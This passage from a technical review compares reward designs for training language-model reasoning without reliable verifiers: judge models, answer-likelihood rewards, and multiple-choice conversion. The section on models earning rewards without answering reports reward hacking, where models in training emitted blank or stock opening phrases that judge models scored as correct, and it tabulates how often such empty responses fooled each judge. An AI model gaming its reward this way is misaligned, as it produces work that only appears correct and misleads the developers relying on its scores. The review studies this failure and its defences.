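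It accepted 78.7% of the 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, an improvement on 22.2%. But this sample contains no answers that Gemini rejected, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, ran a more demanding test. They had people mark eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions. They calculated how often each verifier ranked a correct response above a wrong one, counting ties as half, so that guessing scores 0.5. The rule-based verifier scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.61 on general questions, while General-Verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69. The sample is small, but it suggests that General-Verifier was only modestly better than rules on general questions and slightly worse on mathematics.

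The effect on training was also modest. Ma and colleagues trained two copies of a 4B model for 120 steps, one with each verifier. The copy trained with General-Verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1% for the copy trained with rules, and its lead on SuperGPQA and the mathematics tests was only 0.4 points. These gains are surprisingly small, given that the rules miss more than three quarters of the answers Gemini accepts. One likely reason is that a model can learn to write its answers in a form the rules accept.

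A judge also takes up memory and has to write a verdict on every rollout. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used General-Verifier as a baseline in runs of about 4,000 steps, with 16 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. That comes to about 512,000 verdicts per run.

### How models earn rewards without answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model many times larger than General-Verifier. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model being trained ended up producing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking these as correct, even though it was given the reference answer.

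They then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and a few stock openings. On a set of general questions, the judges accepted them this often:

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most successful empty response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
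| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The average understates the danger, because a model trained with reinforcement learning will find and repeat whichever trick works best. Results also varied by subject. On a set of competition mathematics problems, General-Verifier accepted a blank space as a correct answer 66.8% of the time. The length penalty in General-Reasoner's reward would hardly discourage a blank answer when the correct answer is a single number.

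The most effective defence was to train the judge on examples of the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task, and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models. The 7B version accepted none of the ten empty responses on the general questions and still agreed closely with human markers on real answers, but the 32B version accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on questions from NaturalReasoning. The tests also cover only tricks the researchers had thought of, and a model in training keeps producing new ones.

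Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not help reliably and sometimes made things worse. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped a lot, plausibly because a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then approves its own solution. But some answers can't be marked without the question. If the reference is "40 million" and the model answers "40% of its deposits", the judge needs the bank's total deposits, 100 million, from the question.

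### Using the model's own probability as the reward

The alternative uses the model's own probabilities instead of a judge. The model writes its reasoning and answer as usual. The trainer then replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and reads off the probability the model gives each reference token. These probabilities should be high if the reasoning leads towards the right answer. This step takes much less compute than a written verdict because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

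Three methods from 2025 turn these probabilities into a reward differently. Call the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens p₁ to pₙ.

**VeriFree**, from Zhou and colleagues, multiplies them, which gives the probability of the whole answer:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average exact-match reward over many answers sampled after the same reasoning. Using it directly makes the training signal less noisy than sampling a single answer would. VeriFree also trains the model to produce the reference answer after its reasoning, weighting this by R so that poor reasoning has little effect.

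**RLPR**, from Yu and colleagues, takes the average instead:

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

It then subtracts the average calculated the same way but without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtracted value is the same for every rollout on a question, so it would cancel out when GRPO compares them. The floor at zero changes the training because it gives no credit to reasoning that makes the answer less likely than no reasoning at all.

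*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced **JEPO**, which aims to raise the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability over all the reasoning the model might write. Nobody can calculate that average, but by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The simplest version therefore rewards each rollout with ln(p₁ × … × pₙ), the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, which raises a lower bound on the goal. A better version averages the whole-answer probabilities of several rollouts before taking the logarithm. Its bound gets closer to the true value as the number of rollouts grows.

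### A worked example

Take the question about the bank's lost share, with "40%" as the reference and two tokens, "40" and "%". In rollout A, the model divides 40 by 100. In rollout B, it divides 40 by 140 and gets 29%. The probabilities below are invented:

| | "40" | "%" | VeriFree (product) | Average | RLPR (after subtraction) | Log of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
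| Rollout B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.425 | 0 | −3.22 |
| No reasoning | 0.30 | 0.80 | – | 0.55 | – | – |

All three methods score A higher than B. The plain average gives B undeserved credit because the percent sign is easy to predict after any number, but RLPR's floor removes that credit.

For JEPO, the average of the two logarithms is −1.77, while the logarithm of the average probability, ln 0.38, is −0.97. To find what each rollout contributed, JEPO subtracts the value calculated from the other rollouts. A gets −0.97 − (−3.22) = +2.25, and B gets −0.97 − (−0.33) = −0.64. (Tang and colleagues rescale and cap these numbers before using them.)

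JEPO also trains the model on the reference answer itself. Zhou and colleagues object that this teaches the model to write the right answer after reasoning that doesn't support it, such as "40%" after B's wrong division. This is a fair criticism of the simple version, which gives A and B equal weight. In the version with several rollouts, the weights are proportional to the probabilities, so A would get about 95% and B 5%. But if every rollout were as bad as B, JEPO's weights would still add up to one, whereas VeriFree would hardly train on the answer at all.

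### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with General-Verifier on 61,000 questions from WebInstruct-verified. They kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens and used the same data for both methods.

| Base model and test | Before training | General-Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
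| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The two methods perform almost equally well, which favours VeriFree because it uses less compute. For the 8B model, VeriFree also reached a given accuracy in fewer steps.

Yu and colleagues got a less favourable result for VeriFree when they ran it on Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 49.4% over seven tests, compared with 53.6% for RLPR and 52.0% for General-Reasoner, the model Ma and colleagues trained with General-Verifier. General-Reasoner was trained on a different selection of questions, so its gap to RLPR is only a rough guide. Yu and colleagues' own run with a rule-based verifier is a better comparison. It scored 52.6%, so replacing the rules with probability gained one point on Qwen. The gain was 3.8 points on Llama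 3.1 8B and 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B.

Replacing RLPR's average with the likelihood of the whole answer, without limiting its length, lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. The untrained model scored 41.4%. This suggests that VeriFree's seven-token limit on answer length is important.

In these comparisons, each new method did best in the paper that introduced it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested the main variants side by side on two 3B models. On mathematics problems with short answers, all of them performed close to ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, but the logarithmic rewards did worse when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token. With random sampling, Qwen2.5-3B scored 44.2% on the MATH test after log-probability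 training and 55.4% after ordinary training. The logarithm heavily penalises giving the right answer a tiny probability, so the model learns to spread probability over more answers.

### GeneralThinker

Like basic GRPO, these methods don't distinguish good reasoning tokens from bad ones. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, tried to assign credit to individual tokens. They score the whole rollout by the log-probability of the reference answer. They then put the reference answer into the prompt and calculate how much more probable each reasoning token becomes than under a frozen copy of the starting model that hasn't seen the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better get more of the credit. They limit this adjustment so that it can't change the sign of the advantage.

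They trained small Qwen2.5 models on about 21,000 general and mathematical questions:

| Average accuracy | Starting model | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability reward | GeneralThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mathematics and science tests | 28.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| Four general tests | 31.2 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

On the general tests, most of the improvement over right-or-wrong rewards comes from the log-probability reward, and the finer credit adds only 0.7 points. On the mathematics and science tests, the finer credit appears to add 2.5 points, but more than half of that comes from GeneralThinker solving four more of the 40 competition problems in AMC23. Much of the rest comes from GPQA, where every version scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Without limits on the adjustment, the finer credit lowered the general average to 34.3%.

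The comparison did not include a judge model, so it shows an advantage only over strict matching. The method also needs two extra model passes per rollout. Piao and Park acknowledge that the token scores may reward wording or formatting that merely hints at the answer.

### Proofs and other long answers

The strongest reason to use probability is that it might work on paragraph-long answers, such as the bank passage's explanation of why depositors ran, where rules and judges are weakest. For answers this long, the product of the token probabilities is useless as a reward because the differences between products are far too small to train on. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.00001. If worse reasoning lowers each probability to 0.7, the product is about 0.00000002. The average probabilities still differ by 0.1, and the logarithms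 of the products by 6.7.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on data that was increasingly hard to check automatically. On MATH, where a program can compare the answers, JEPO did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a 70B model on 22,000 problems from the Numina collection, at least 40% of which had answers the program couldn't check. When a judge model helped to mark the results, JEPO did slightly better than rule-based training, particularly on the uncheckable problems. Combining the two methods, with JEPO used only for questions where no rollout passed the rule, did well on both measures. The judge was a 70B Llama model deciding by majority vote, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues give reason to distrust that setup. But the judge marked only the tests, so the model couldn't learn to fool it during training.

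Finally, they trained 8B and 70B models on mathematical proofs. Models trained with JEPO predicted unseen reference proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data. The researchers didn't have the models write proofs to be graded, so the result shows only that the models got better at predicting human-written proofs, not that they could prove things themselves.

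Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried proofs, with more discouraging results, shown here for Qwen2.5-3B. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference proofs, so lower is better.

| Training | MATH accuracy | Perplexity on proofs | Tokens of reasoning before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Whole-answer probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Per-token average (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 |
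| Log-probability | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 |

Reasoning greatly raised accuracy on mathematics with short answers. On proofs, VeriFree learned nothing, as expected from the arithmetic. The other two rewards matched supervised fine-tuning, but only because the model stopped reasoning; the few tokens left were mostly formatting. In a separate test on proofs, JEPO also ended with only 14 tokens of reasoning and a perplexity of 2.78.

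They traced the start of this collapse to the untrained model, which tended to give the reference answer a higher probability when its reasoning was shorter. Penalising short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse. Tang and colleagues used larger models and trained for about ten times as long, which may explain why JEPO beat fine-tuning in their experiment. Reasoning may therefore still help with long answers, given enough computation. At the scale of most of the experiments here, training with these rewards on long answers becomes a form of fine-tuning that takes more computation.

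### Different wordings and wrong references

Probability also depends on how the reference answer is worded. Suppose the reference answer to the bank question is "two fifths" and rollout A's reasoning ends with "40/100 = 0.4". The model might give "two" a probability of 0.02 and "fifths" 0.9, for a product of 0.018. Another rollout that ends with "two out of every five" might get 0.54. Both rollouts are right, but VeriFree would reward the second thirty times as much because of its phrasing.

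One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable answers. Tang and colleagues point out that listing them all is rarely possible, and conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage wherever a good verifier exists. Zhou and colleagues tried a partial version in mathematics, collecting several equivalent answers to each problem, and found a slight improvement. Mathematics is probably the easiest case, though, because a number can be written in far fewer ways than an explanation of, for example, a bank run.

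A wrong reference answer can do more harm with a logarithmic reward than with a judge. Suppose the reference mistakenly gives "60%", the share of deposits the bank kept. If all eight rollouts correctly answer "40%", a competent judge rejects all of them, every advantage is zero, and the mistake does no harm. With a logarithmic reward, the rollouts still get different scores. A rollout that confuses the money lost with the money left might raise the probability of "60%" from 0.0001 to 0.01, which increases its reward by 4.6, and training would then reinforce the confusion. VeriFree is safer here because the same change increases its reward by less than 0.01.

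Mistakes can be harder to detect in longer references. In a well-written explanation, most words are easy to predict from the ones before them, so the average probability can be high even if the explanation is false. RLPR subtracts the score computed without reasoning, which removes some of this effect but doesn't separate true explanations from false ones. If a method also trains directly on the reference answer, as JEPO does, the model learns to repeat the false explanation.

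## Turning passages into multiple-choice questions

Rules, judge models and probability rewards work poorly when the reference answer is a paragraph. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem because the model answers with a letter, however long the options are. Converting a passage into a short-answer question tends to lose explanations, such as why a bank's depositors hurried to withdraw their money, but a multiple-choice option can hold the whole explanation.

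The drawback of multiple-choice questions is that the correct answer appears among the options, so the model can pick it by luck or by finding faults in the wrong options, called distractors. The format is useful only if such shortcuts earn little of the reward.

### How Golden Goose works

Lu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, call their method Golden Goose. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions:

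1. GPT-5 picks a continuous stretch of a text that contains several important reasoning steps.
2. It replaces the stretch with a blank and keeps the removed words as the reference answer.
3. It writes at least ten distractors, which should resemble the removed words in style and length but be wrong.
4. The model in training receives the text with the blank and a list of options in random order. It reasons and then names an option.
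5. A program checks whether this is the correct option.

The last step works the same way in every subject and needs no judge model. If the source is a messy web page, GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a passage of 100 to 600 words that is worth learning from. If the page has no such passage, GPT-5 returns nothing. The removed words may therefore come from GPT-5's summary rather than the page's original text.

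Suppose GPT-5 removed the second sentence of the bank passage. Here are the correct option and three invented distractors:

| Option | How easily a model could reject it |
|---|---|
| Each depositor had reason to leave before the others, because the bank could not pay everyone at once. | Correct |
| Each depositor had reason to wait for the others, because the bank would pay the last to leave in full. | Easily, since the bank lost 40% of its deposits in two days |
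| Each depositor had reason to leave before the others, because the bank paid a bonus on early withdrawals. | Easily, since banks don't do this |
| Each depositor had reason to leave before the others, because the central bank had not yet stepped in. | With difficulty |

The last distractor is the most useful because, without it, a model could find the answer by rejecting two silly options and would not need to understand bank runs. It is also the riskiest because it isn't clearly false. The central bank's delay gives depositors a reason to worry but doesn't explain why each would want to withdraw before the others, so the original sentence is the better answer. Still, a model that chose the distractor after sensible reasoning would receive no reward.

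### Nine options instead of three

Lu and colleagues also tried an open-ended version, in which the model writes the missing text and a judge model compares it with the original. They gave ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small reasoning model that had used up most of its training data, 16 attempts at each mathematics question. It failed all 16 on more than 83% of the questions, mainly because it ignored the blank and solved the whole problem from scratch. They describe this behavior as common in models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. The 83% figure therefore mostly reflects one model's failure to follow an unusual instruction, and is weak evidence against open-ended masked prediction in general.

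The number of options also made a large difference. With three options, most questions were too easy, because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out what was missing. With nine options, this strategy worked less well within the model's limited output length. Over 70% of the questions were then effective examples, which the model answered correctly in some of its 16 attempts but not all.

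However, a model that chose at random would do even better by this measure. With nine options, its chance of being wrong all 16 times is (8/9)^16, or about 15%, and its chance of being right all 16 times is practically zero. About 85% of the questions would therefore have mixed results, even though the model had solved none of them.

ProRL-1.5B-v2 clearly wasn't always guessing, because it got 16 out of 16 on most three-option questions, which a random guesser would almost never do. It is harder to tell how much of the 70% figure for nine options comes from luck. The average success rate would help, since a random guesser averages about 1.8 out of 16. Testing the model on the options without the passage would also help, but Lu and colleagues don't report such a test.

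A rare success gets a larger advantage than a routine one, so a lucky guess can have a large effect on a single update. But lucky guesses follow good and bad reasoning equally often, so over many questions their effects should roughly cancel out, leaving noise and wasted computation. Answering by elimination is probably the more serious problem because it works reliably, so training will reinforce it.

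### Results in mathematics, coding and science

If the model had learned only to guess and eliminate answer options, it should not improve on tests without them. Lu and colleagues used 15 tests, and only GPQA-Diamond is a conventional multiple-choice exam. The others mostly require the model to work out a number, write a program, follow instructions or solve a puzzle.

They first added their dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, to the old training data for ProRL-1.5B-v2. In 1,100 GPU-hours of training, the model gained 2.71 points in mathematics, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science. The same amount of training on the old data alone had added less than a point in each. They also compared a version trained on RLVE, hand-built environments that generate new problems automatically. With similar computation, RLVE was very effective in mathematics but added only 0.62 points in science.

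The other main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the stronger model that had stalled on the old data even sooner:

| Tests | Before training | Old data, 333 steps | Old data, 156 more steps | GooseReason added, 270 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of 6) | 68.21 | 71.65 | 70.36 | 73.83 |
| Coding (average of 6) | 42.63 | 53.46 | 53.89 | 55.70 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 60.26 | 64.39 | 62.87 | 66.79 |
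| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.36 | 76.11 | 76.24 | 76.39 |
| Reasoning Gym (puzzles) | 33.98 | 80.10 | 81.06 | 81.28 |

The run with the new questions was 114 steps longer, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The extra steps probably don't explain the difference, because mathematics and science scores were falling on the old data. The smaller model's two runs also used equal computation. In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct from the beginning for 200 steps, and the version with GooseReason scored higher at the same number of steps.

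About 78% of the 2.18-point gain in mathematics comes from just 60 questions, 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The same questions account for about 81% of the decline on the old data. On GPQA-Diamond, the 2.40-point gain is about five questions out of 198.

Coding provides better evidence. Five of the six coding tests rose by between 2.1 and 3.9 points, and the sixth rose by 0.36. These tests require complete programs, whereas the new coding questions only ask the model to pick the missing lines from a list. Some practice at writing programs continued throughout, though. NVIDIA's page for the finished model, *GooseReason-4B-Instruct*, gives the training mixture as 55% old data and 15% each of new mathematics, coding and science questions. (The page also gives the earlier IFEval score as 79.11 instead of 76.11. If that is correct, the model got worse at following instructions.)

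These results are good evidence that training on the new questions improved more than test-taking skill, but they don't show that the multiple-choice format was responsible. The old data had run low, so almost any sound new questions might have helped, and no run added a similar number of new short-answer questions for comparison.

### Where the 0.7 million questions came from

The full title of the Golden Goose paper promises unlimited tasks from "unverifiable internet text". In fact, all the questions in GooseReason-0.7M came from datasets that already paired questions with solutions:

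| Subject | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 235,836 | AoPS-Instruct, problems and solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics |
| Coding | 281,793 | rStar-Coder, machine-written problems with solutions by another model |
| Science | 155,496 | MegaScience, questions and answers taken from textbooks |

Earlier RLVR datasets mostly left this material out because there was no way to check it. Many of the forum problems require a proof, many of the textbook questions need several paragraphs of explanation, and the programs had no tests. Turning a missing step into a list of options makes all three usable. Lu and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the dataset, or more than 450,000 questions, is effective for ProRL-1.5B-v2. That is 13 times as many as remained in the old data, although guessing makes this count less reliable in the same way.

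Each source already supplied a clear problem and a solution broken into steps, so GPT-5 only had to choose which steps to hide. The sources limit the range of subjects. Nearly four fifths of the questions are mathematics or coding, and the rest come from a textbook collection that is itself mostly mathematics.

The coding questions have a further weakness, which is that nobody had run their "correct" options against tests. rStar-Coder generated about 1.66 million problems but obtained working test cases for only 380,000, and Golden Goose used a part of the dataset that has no tests. The "correct" option is whatever the other model wrote, so a distractor could conceivably be the better code.

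### Cybersecurity questions from raw web pages

Lu and colleagues used ordinary web pages only for cybersecurity. They started from the text that *Primus* (2025) had released for training cybersecurity models. Some of it comes from Wikipedia, security companies and MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues known attack techniques. The rest is similar text filtered from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. The team made about 180,000 questions from this text. Some of the blanks were easy to fill from the surrounding text, so the team removed every question that the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts.

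One published example starts from a post about file names. The writer had chosen thousands of names that a file system's indexing formula would map to the same value, and the system could not create more than 61 of the files. The missing text begins by explaining that an attacker who shares a folder with a victim can block the creation of a file whose name the attacker knows in advance. One distractor claims that such attacks *always* halt the system, and another that they can block *any* file, even in private folders. Sweeping claims like these often give away wrong answers in exams. A third distractor describes deliberate name collisions as a practical way to disrupt file handling, which seems roughly true.

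After only 100 steps of training on these questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved on all three cybersecurity tests:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-MCQ (threat intelligence) | 63.44 | 73.79 | +10.35 |
| CyberMetric (general security knowledge) | 89.78 | 92.05 | +2.27 |
| SecEval (foundations of security) | 70.44 | 71.14 | +0.70 |
| Average | 74.55 | 78.99 | +4.44 |

CTI-MCQ accounts for 78% of the improvement, and all three tests are multiple-choice. The "MCQ" in CTI-MCQ stands for "multiple-choice questions", *RedSage* (2026) describes CyberMetric's questions as having four options, and *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes SecEval as "multiple-choice, multiple-option". Unlike the coding results, this experiment therefore can't show whether the skill carries over to other formats.

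Lu and colleagues report results for only one part of the CTI-Bench benchmark, the multiple-choice test CTI-MCQ. The benchmark's other tasks include tracing a vulnerability to its root cause, predicting its severity score and picking out attack techniques from an incident report.

Golden Goose also presents its trained model as a new state of the art because it beat the Primus models, which had twice as many parameters and extensive cybersecurity training. But its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was already ahead, averaging 74.55 against 67.93 for the best Primus model. Golden Goose does look better when the gains are compared, which is fairer. It added 4.44 points, while the best Primus model improved on its own starting point by 1.44 despite far more training. Even this comparison is rough, because the two methods started from different models.

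### What makes a distractor useful

A group based at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied the effect of the options directly. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that a rollout with wrong reasoning still picks the right option as

(1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the share of such cases in which the model simply guesses. In the remaining cases the model favours some option, and s is the chance that it favours the correct one, for example because the distractors look silly.

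With four options, λ = 0.4 and s = 0.5 (all invented values), the chance of an undeserved reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4/4 = 40%. Using nine options lowers it to 34%. Keeping four options but writing better distractors, so that s falls to 0.25, lowers it to 25%. Adding options directly reduces only the guessing term (0.4/4), so it can't make up for distractors that nobody would choose.

Guo and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, using 8,004 ten-option questions for training and 1,413 for testing. They made easier versions by removing distractors at random, then trained two instruction-tuned models on each version. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the number of options in training matched the number in the test:

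| Training questions | Llama 3.1 8B, two-option test | Llama 3.1 8B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, two-option test | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| Ten options | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

The number of options in training made much less difference when results were averaged over tests with two, four, six, eight and ten options. Qwen2-7B averaged 58.9% after training with two options and 58.8% after training with ten. Models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often when they had ten options. Reinforcement learning on such questions evidently teaches models partly the format itself. This may explain some of the improvement in cybersecurity, although Golden Goose trained with nine options and CyberMetric has four.

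To measure the quality of distractors, Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. They defined a distractor's strength as its share of the model's wrong answers. They then trained on two-option questions that paired the correct answer with its weakest, strongest or a random distractor. These are the scores on the ten-option test:

| Distractor used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2-7B |
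|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| All nine original distractors | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Weak distractors clearly hurt training. With them, the share of questions that the model always answered correctly rose quickly, and its reasoning got shorter. Choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one added less than a point, perhaps because most distractors in MMLU-Pro are already reasonable. The evidence for avoiding weak distractors is therefore stronger than the evidence for searching for the best ones.

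Guo and colleagues may be too generous in concluding that strong distractors make reinforcement learning effective even with two options. When they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, on two-option questions, its score on the ten-option test rose by only 0.29 points, from 62.63 to 62.92. Training on ten options raised it to 67.94.

### Rewriting weak distractors

The same researchers then built Iterative Distractor Curation, a procedure for improving existing questions. A language model replaces distractors that the model being trained never picks. Once the model picks every distractor at least sometimes, the procedure tries to replace the weakest one with a stronger one. The researchers ran seven rounds, which took about an hour and a half for roughly 10,000 questions, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

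They tried it on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and compared it with several ways of removing the options. The figures are average accuracy on five medical tests, four of them multiple-choice:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
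| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Questions rewritten as short-answer questions | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Improved distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's main gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are measured against the untrained models. Training with the new distractors added 1.73 and 2.45 points over training with the original options. It beat the best short-answer version by 1.73 points for Qwen and 0.99 for Llama. On PubMedQA, the only test that isn't multiple-choice, Llama did slightly worse with the new distractors than with no training.

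Two details in the paper call for some caution. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment three times to check that the gains over the original options were stable. But the averages listed for the original options, 39.33 and 48.59, almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the main results, so the repeats may confirm only that training helps. The paper also follows one medical question through the procedure to show how its distractors improve, but the options printed at the end are identical to those at the beginning. This could be an editing mistake, or eight samples could be too few to measure a distractor's strength, so that the same options seemed useless in one round and effective in another.

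A separate experiment on the law questions in MMLU-Pro does show a gain over the original options, from 68.32% to 71.05% averaged over three runs, but the test has only about 100 questions.

The procedure also seems to reduce undeserved rewards. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged a sample of responses, and people checked its verdicts. The share of responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning fell from 26% with the original MedQA options to 11% with the improved distractors. Going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro lowered the share from 24.1% to 9.5%.

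Making distractors more tempting increases the risk that one of them is correct. For 222 of 5,000 checked questions (4.4%), the language model had at some point proposed a distractor with the same meaning as the right answer. For example, it offered "thiamine" as a wrong alternative to "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues use a language model to catch these cases. Golden Goose asks GPT-5 for incorrect distractors but has no such check afterwards, because Lu and colleagues considered the questions from their existing datasets good enough without further processing. Explanations several sentences long rarely mean exactly the same as the right answer, but they can be partly right, as with the central bank's delay.

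### Keeping the options or removing them

The most direct comparison of the two formats comes from a system that makes both kinds of question from documents. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, had one model play two roles. As Challenger, it reads a document and writes either a four-option question or a short-answer question. As Reasoner, it tries to answer without seeing the document. They used 20,000 documents and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either or both formats:

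| Training questions | Seven mathematics tests | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Multiple-choice only | 46.9 | 35.7 |
| Short-answer only | 52.5 | 31.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Each training format gave the best results on the tests that resemble it. The mathematics tests ask for an answer without options, while three of the four general tests are multiple-choice. This fits the finding that models adapt to the format they are trained on. Multiple-choice training still raised the mathematics average by 6.6 points, so the models learned more than the format.

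Part of the advantage of multiple-choice questions on general tests may come from the checker. SPICE marks short answers with Math-Verify and exact matching, which reject many correct answers outside mathematics. A better checker might narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing the formats works best overall, reporting averages of 44.9 for the mix and 43.7 for short-answer questions alone. But the two columns above imply an average of 45.0 for the latter, so the benefit of mixing is doubtful.

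SPICE also shows how guessing can make an impossible question appear to be the right difficulty. The Challenger earns the highest reward, 1, when the Reasoner gets half of its eight attempts right. If the Reasoner can't answer a four-option question and guesses blindly, the most likely result is two correct out of eight, which earns the Challenger 0.82 under the paper's formula. An equally impossible short-answer question would normally get no correct answers and earn 0.04. This gives the Challenger a strong incentive to make its impossible questions multiple-choice.

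Options can also give away an answer that the model is supposed to work out. In one of SPICE's published examples, the Reasoner has to use the geometry of eclipses to calculate how far an imaginary planet is from its star. The correct option is 149,600,000 km, which is also the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A model that remembers this number could choose it without calculating anything.

Some developers avoid these problems by removing the options. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent converted multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions into short-answer questions so that the model couldn't simply guess. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of two other reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, also convert or discard multiple-choice questions.

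Removing the options brings back the problem of checking the answer, so Du and colleagues trained a judge model and shortened the reference answers to make judging easier. Their Qwen3-30B-A3B model improved from 70.9% to 82.8% on the 2025 AIME, but this is weak evidence for the conversion, which they didn't test separately. The training also allowed much longer reasoning, up to 128,000 tokens, and included a new way to keep the model's answers varied. AIME answers are whole numbers, so they suit short-answer training.

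The MedQA results are more informative. Removing the options made almost no difference for Qwen and added 1.0 to 1.5 points for Llama. But exam questions about a diagnosis usually have a short answer even without the options, unlike the question about why the bank's depositors hurried to leave. Du and colleagues also deleted questions whose reference answers were too long.

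## Predicting the next token, scored right or wrong

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), by Dong and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to write questions or answer options. The model reasons about how a text continues, and the actual continuation is the reference answer. Any position in any document can become a question, even one inside an explanation or a disagreement.

### The argument for rewards in pretraining

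A few months before RPT appeared, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argued in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that models should learn to reason through rewards during pretraining, not only afterwards. A model that reads "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can lower its penalty by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. Han and colleagues suspected that habits like this limit what a model can discover in later reinforcement learning.

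Han and colleagues draw their main analogy from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning, while its stronger successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Because the two systems differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning won every game against one that had only imitated top players. Against agents trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on how heavily training penalised those agents for drifting from the play they had imitated.

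The penalty therefore matters. Han and colleagues accept that with unlimited training and no penalty, both routes could end at the same strategy. They thought language models would generally produce gibberish without such a penalty, but Dong and colleagues trained without one a few months later.

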